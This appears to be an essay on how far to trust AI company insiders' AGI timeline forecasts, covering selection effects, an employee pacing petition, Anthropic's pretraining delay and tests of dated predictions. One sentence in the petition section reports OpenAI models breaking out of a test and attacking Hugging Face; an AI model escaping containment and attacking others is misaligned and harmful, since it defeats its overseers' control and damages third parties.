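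Changes in an insider's timeline are more informative than the timeline they started with, because selection can explain why a new employee arrives expecting AGI in 2030 but not why, two years later, the same person expects it in 2028. If selection picked people whose estimates were too early by chance, Van den Steen's result suggests that their timelines should lengthen as they learn more.

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010, so the kind of people who join AI companies can't explain why his AGI forecast moved more than a year closer between June and October 2026. But many outsiders also shortened their timelines in 2026 after seeing public results. A forecaster looking for signs of private information should ask how much further insiders moved than outsiders who had seen the same public evidence.

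Colleagues can reinforce each other's views after joining, and employees who lose faith in short timelines may leave, which makes the remaining staff look more convinced. A survey could account for these departures by asking the same employees every year, including after they leave.

### How far employees share their leaders' views

Not all staff at the leading companies share their leaders' timelines. When Greenblatt analysed Anthropic's prediction, he cautioned that most Anthropic employees might not share it. An OpenAI employee wrote on LessWrong that most colleagues had no strong beliefs about where their work was leading, much as ordinary Amazon employees have none about delivery drones. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year the employee had worked there, and many of the people most worried about AI had refused to join or had left.

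If many ordinary employees at AI companies have no firm view on timelines, then selection for short timelines is weaker among them than among founders. It also limits how strong the private evidence can be, since many people close to that evidence remain unconvinced. But having no firm view is different from disagreeing with short timelines, and many employees never see the most important results.

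In July 2026 a large group of employees publicly asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The statement's signers include Amodei, Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures at the start of August.

People who only wanted to promote their companies would be unlikely to ask for a way to slow them down, so the statement is evidence that many signers are sincerely worried. But signing was not very risky. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and a copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from the day of publication (akrolsmir, 2026) shows that 267 of the 1,134 signers were anonymous. The statement also brought the companies political attention. Within a week, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future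 of Responsible AI Innovation* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026) announced the congressman's support and cited the warnings of "the people building them".

The statement provides little evidence about dates. The signers wrote that leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", which describes the companies' beliefs and gives no year or probability. Someone who put the chance of automation by 2030 at 10% could have signed it as a precaution. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes how much the signers disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

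The signers' personal comments vary just as much on timing. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, wrote that the leading companies were "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he did not know whether or when a slowdown might be necessary. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher with a decade in AI, wrote that the speed of progress kept surprising her however often she updated her predictions, and Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years at Google evaluating what AI can do, called the recent pace "a shock". If selection had simply filled the companies with people whose timelines were too short, those people should have found progress slower than they expected. But people who did find it slower had less reason to sign, and even less reason to leave a comment.

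The signers were also a small minority. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signers | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

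Mowshowitz concluded that many employees expect automated research to accelerate soon and are terrified of what might follow. That is probably true of many signers, but we can't infer from their number how common the view is among their colleagues. The other 96% may have disagreed, feared the consequences of signing or never got around to it. A week or so earlier, OpenAI models had broken out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Some employees may have signed because that incident alarmed them about control, without changing their view of when AGI would arrive.

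### Anthropic's delay

Actions that set a company back are better evidence of sincerity than statements. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes him explaining that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

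It is hard to judge from outside how much the delay sets Anthropic back. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another thought an employee would expose a fake delay. A third noted that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety work, which is harder to explain as part of a normal training cycle.

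Anthropic may also gain something from a delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and that many recruits had joined because of one of its responsible practices. If a delay helps with hiring, Anthropic loses less than six weeks of missed work would suggest.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought his model slightly underestimated the effect. Other research at Anthropic continues during the delay. By this estimate, the company gave up little progress towards AGI, even if it risked losing customers to competitors with newer models.

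The delay makes it less likely that Amodei's warnings are only marketing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he had already argued that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer and that companies should slow down. He acted on that view within months, at some cost. But a sincere person can be wrong about dates, and the decision didn't depend on a particular date. An executive who expected powerful AI in 2035 could have made the same choice because he thought a stolen copy of the next model would be dangerous.

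## How insiders' dated predictions have turned out

Forecasters can also test insiders' claims instead of trusting or dismissing them. If a company leader's predictions usually come true late by a fairly steady amount, forecasters can correct for the delay whatever its cause. This requires predictions with dates and clear outcomes, but insiders seldom provide both. Outsiders therefore often have to work out what a prediction implies before they can check it.

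### Greenblatt's test of Anthropic's prediction

Greenblatt published the most detailed test with Redwood Research in November 2025, on Anthropic's expectation of powerful AI by early 2027. He set a deadline of July 2027 but also wanted milestones that would show sooner who was right. Anthropic had offered almost none for 2026, so he derived his own by working backwards from powerful AI in March 2027.

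His starting point was *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up AI research until it overtakes people. AI in that scenario reaches roughly the level of powerful AI in September 2027. Greenblatt thought that real AI in October 2025 matched the scenario's June 2025. To arrive by March 2027, AI would have to cover 27 months of the scenario in 17, or about 60% of the time. That gave him this path:

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do at the company |
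|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Not applicable | Virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Not applicable | Virtually all AI R&D |

A speed-up of 3 times means AI helps the company as much as if all its research engineers worked three times as fast, including in meetings and design work. Greenblatt's own forecast for December 2026 was 1.75 times, about the path's level in March.

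His 6% estimate for powerful AI by early 2027 rested mainly on trends. METR's time horizons were on course to reach 16 hours at a 50% success rate by the end of 2026, and 3 hours at an 80% success rate. Both are far short of what automating research engineering would require. He also doubted that partial automation would speed up progress enough, because making engineers 10 times faster might accelerate AI progress by only about 70%. A breakthrough could beat the trend, but he thought breakthroughs that large happened about once a decade.

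Greenblatt wrote in advance how the results should change his and Anthropic's views. If engineers were about 3 times faster by June, he would raise his 6% to about 15%. If his own forecast proved right, Anthropic should lengthen its timelines a lot and he would lengthen his slightly. If progress fell between the two paths, he would shorten his timelines and Anthropic should probably lengthen its own.

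### How 2026 compared with both paths

AI progress passed Greenblatt's forecast early, and by March he had roughly doubled his probability of full AI R&D automation by the end of 2028. He explained to Redwood Research's readers that several models in a row had exceeded his expectations, and that he expected companies to use much more computing power for training in 2026. He had also seen AI finish software projects that would take people months or years, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself.

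He admitted that he had underestimated AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had expected it to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but it looked more like 20 times as long, and he thought more than 100 times was plausible. An AI that can easily test its own work can keep correcting its errors until the project is done.

Anthropic then reported a much larger effect than Greenblatt believed. Its documentation for Mythos Preview, a model from around April 2026, cited a staff survey in which employees estimated that AI made them about 4 times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt objected that outsiders could not tell what the figure meant. If staff meant that last week's work would take them four times as long without AI, the benefit could be much smaller than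 fourfold, because people use AI for low-value work they would otherwise skip. A previous survey, on Opus 4.6, had only 16 respondents, and their estimates of the gain ranged from 30% to 700%.

Greenblatt's own guesses, both made with low confidence, were about 1.55 times for all technical work and 1.75 times for research engineering. The second figure equals his forecast for December, so by his estimate engineers were about eight months ahead of his forecast and only about a month behind the Anthropic path.

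He also calculated what a true fourfold gain would do. In his model, the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. Four times the labour gives 4^0.55, or about 2.15 times the algorithmic progress. He attributed two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to bigger training runs:

2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

AI progress would therefore be about 1.75 times as fast. Greenblatt wrote that if he came to believe this, his median for AI R&D parity would move from five years away to about two and a half.

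By November there was evidence for a speed-up of that size. Lifland and colleagues derived a figure of 1.7 times from METR's assessment. Greenblatt's formula, run backwards, converts this to a labour speed-up of about 3.7 times. The Anthropic path had 5 times in September, but only for engineers, who Greenblatt thinks gain more from AI than other staff do. The uncertainty is large. If AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times gives labour speed-ups of about 1.7 to 8 times, which covers both Greenblatt's forecast and the Anthropic path.

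Direct measurements don't settle the question either. People surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids self-reports. It randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This compares two models on one task. If Opus 4.6 already made engineers 1.5 times as fast as working without AI, and the result held for their other work, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast.

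The path's next milestone is the automation of virtually all research engineering in December 2026. Anthropic had not come close by late summer. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that AI agents worked six times as many hours as employees in August. But people had become the bottleneck, because they had to direct the agents and check their work. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

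Anthropic's prediction will probably fail, though by less than Greenblatt expected. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and Mowshowitz puts the chance somewhat below 50%. Powerful AI also has to match Nobel Prize winners in most other fields. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's finding isn't evidence about that step, because progress outside AI research may depend on data that researchers cannot collect quickly. He also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of Anthropic's acceleration.

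### Amodei's prediction about code

In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing practically all of it within a year. The first claim is a forecast, while the second only describes a possibility.

The six months ended in September 2025. The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI wrote about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that companies put into use. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but no better source gave an industry-wide figure near 90%.

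In an interview with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, Amodei called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then said when pressed that it held "on many teams", not uniformly. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Greenblatt concluded in October 2025 that AI wrote about half of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into shared projects. The share was near 90% only on a minority of teams, or if one counted single-use scripts. He took the episode as a reason to distrust Amodei's offhand remarks, and worried more about Amodei's failure to admit the error than about the error itself.

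He also estimated how strongly the miss counts against Amodei. "Three to six months" suggests a median of about 4.5 months and perhaps a 65% chance of success within six, which leaves 35% for failure. A forecaster who had given failure a little over 70% would have assigned the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability Amodei did, a difference of slightly more than one bit, since each bit is a doubling. One bit is modest evidence against a forecaster, and a strong case would require several such misses.

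Greenblatt expected the 90% mark to take 9 to 15 months instead, and later reports fit that range. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI had written all of his code for more than two months. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reported similar claims from OpenAI. Mike Krieger, who leads Anthropic's experimental products group, told an interviewer that Claude was essentially writing itself, which ITPro presented as vindicating Amodei. These statements come from prominent employees rather than a company-wide count, and they were made well after the deadline.

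The share of code written by AI is also weak evidence of how close AGI is. Greenblatt guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of code, it would make engineers less than twice as productive, because it makes low-value code easy to produce. Amodei's prediction came roughly true some months late, but it was less important than it sounded.

### Musk's and Altman's missed dates

In April 2024 Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, regards this as the old forecast with a new date. Marcus says he offered Musk a million-dollar bet each time and got no reply. The two forecasts aren't identical, but both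 put a sweeping change about a year and a half away, so the new date gives forecasters very little information.

Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 is harder to judge. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks it as a miss. Yet Cherny had handed all his coding to an agent by late November 2025, so agents were doing real work at an AI company that year, though few other workplaces had changed that much. Whether the forecast failed depends on how many companies must use agents before agents count as part of the workforce.

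The Ledger had settled five predictions by August 2026. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. Company leaders made three of the four that failed. But the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions it can find, which are probably bolder than most of what the same people say.

### How insiders compare with other forecasters

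Insiders' missed predictions don't show that they forecast worse than anyone else. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public expected much slower progress than occurred. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Company leaders mostly expected it to be a little too fast, and Todd suggests that readers would have done well to assume that what leaders expected in six months would take six to 18.

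Todd had defended listening to AI companies before, so he had some stake in the result, but he also reports his own errors. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He did better on METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. Most forecasters expected 3 hours by the end of 2026, but models reached that in April, and in October Todd's forecast of 6 hours looked on track. The April result also beat the trend behind Greenblatt's 6%.

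The largest error concerned open problems in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

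An earlier tournament shows the same order among outsiders. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, in 2022 superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to four AI results that later occurred, and experts gave 24.6%. Across all 38 resolved questions, including those on climate and weapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Superforecasters' weakness was specific to AI, which is a reason to give their AGI dates less weight than their general record suggests.

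Some outsiders did much better. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI's progress during 2025:

| Measure | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
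| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The respondents' forecasts were close on the first two measures and fairly close on the next two, but too low on Cybench and revenue. Most respondents came to the survey through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They were mostly junior, so few could have had the same access to information as a company leader. Evidently, people who follow AI closely can forecast its benchmarks a year ahead without inside information.

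However, accuracy on benchmarks didn't show whose AGI timelines were right, because respondents who expected such machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how much work remains once AI has passed every test. Todd also points out that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

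### Missed deadlines and the size of the error

Amodei looks worse on the Ledger than in Todd's review because the two methods measure different things. The Ledger records whether an event happened by its date. Todd is interested in how far off the date was. The difference is clear when forecasts that were too fast stand next to forecasts that were too slow:

| Forecast | Expected time | Actual time | Error |
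|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code, judged at Anthropic | 4.5 months | 9 to 15 months, by Greenblatt's estimate | 2 to 3.3 times too fast |
| Greenblatt: research engineers 1.75 times faster | 13 months | About 5 months, by his own guess | 2.6 times too slow |
| AI researchers: AI solves a Millennium-type problem | About 29 years | 21 months | About 17 times too slow |

Only Amodei's predicted event failed to happen by its date. The events that Greenblatt and the surveyed researchers predicted happened before their dates, so both forecasts would be successes if we counted only missed deadlines. But Amodei's error was about the same size as Greenblatt's and far smaller than the surveyed researchers'.

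The better measure depends on the decision. Someone who must have a plan ready before AGI arrives loses more from a forecast that is 17 times too slow than from one that is 3 times too fast, while someone who borrows money on the expectation of AGI by 2027 loses more from the one that is too fast.

Measuring the error has its own bias, because it can be done only after the event has happened. This leaves out predictions that never come true, which are the worst errors an optimist can make. The error in Musk's 2024 forecast still can't be measured. If AI surpasses every individual at the end of 2027, it will have taken 44 months instead of the 20 he guessed, or 2.2 times as long. If that takes until 2040, it will have taken nearly ten times as long as he guessed.

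### Stretching Anthropic's date

Todd's rule amounts to multiplying a company leader's predicted wait by one to three. In March 2025, Anthropic predicted "late 2026 or early 2027". January 2027 is near the middle of that period, about 22 months after the prediction. Applying the rule to that wait gives a range from January 2027 to September 2030, and doubling the wait gives November 2028.

Nobody has tested the rule on a forecast as long as 22 months. Todd based it on events that leaders expected within about six months. The same evidence fits a different rule, in which events arrive up to a year late however long the forecast. Applied here, that rule would give January 2027 to January 2028. The two rules match on short forecasts but differ by more than two and a half years on this one.

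Todd also doesn't say how often events fell within the range of six to 18 months, so a forecaster can't treat September 2030 as a 90% bound. AGI could take longer than the record of past predictions suggests, because benchmark scores and shares of code measure progress on well-defined tasks. It could also come sooner if AI speeds up its own development.

### Counting the same opinion twice

When several well-informed people agree with an insider, a forecaster should check whether they reached that view independently. Lifland and colleagues relied heavily on METR, which relied on evidence from inside Anthropic, so treating all three as independent sources would count much of the same evidence three times.

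Forecasts can also contain hidden deference to insiders. Greenblatt argued for his 6% mostly from public trends, but disclosed in a footnote that it gave some weight to people with very short timelines, including Amodei. Suppose his estimate without them was 4%. A reader who averages that with Anthropic's 50% in log-odds, giving Anthropic a weight of 0.25, gets about 8%. Starting from the published 6%, the same reader gets 11%, and Anthropic's real weight is about 0.35. Forecasters can prevent this double counting by publishing the number they would hold without deferring to anyone, so that readers can choose how much to defer.
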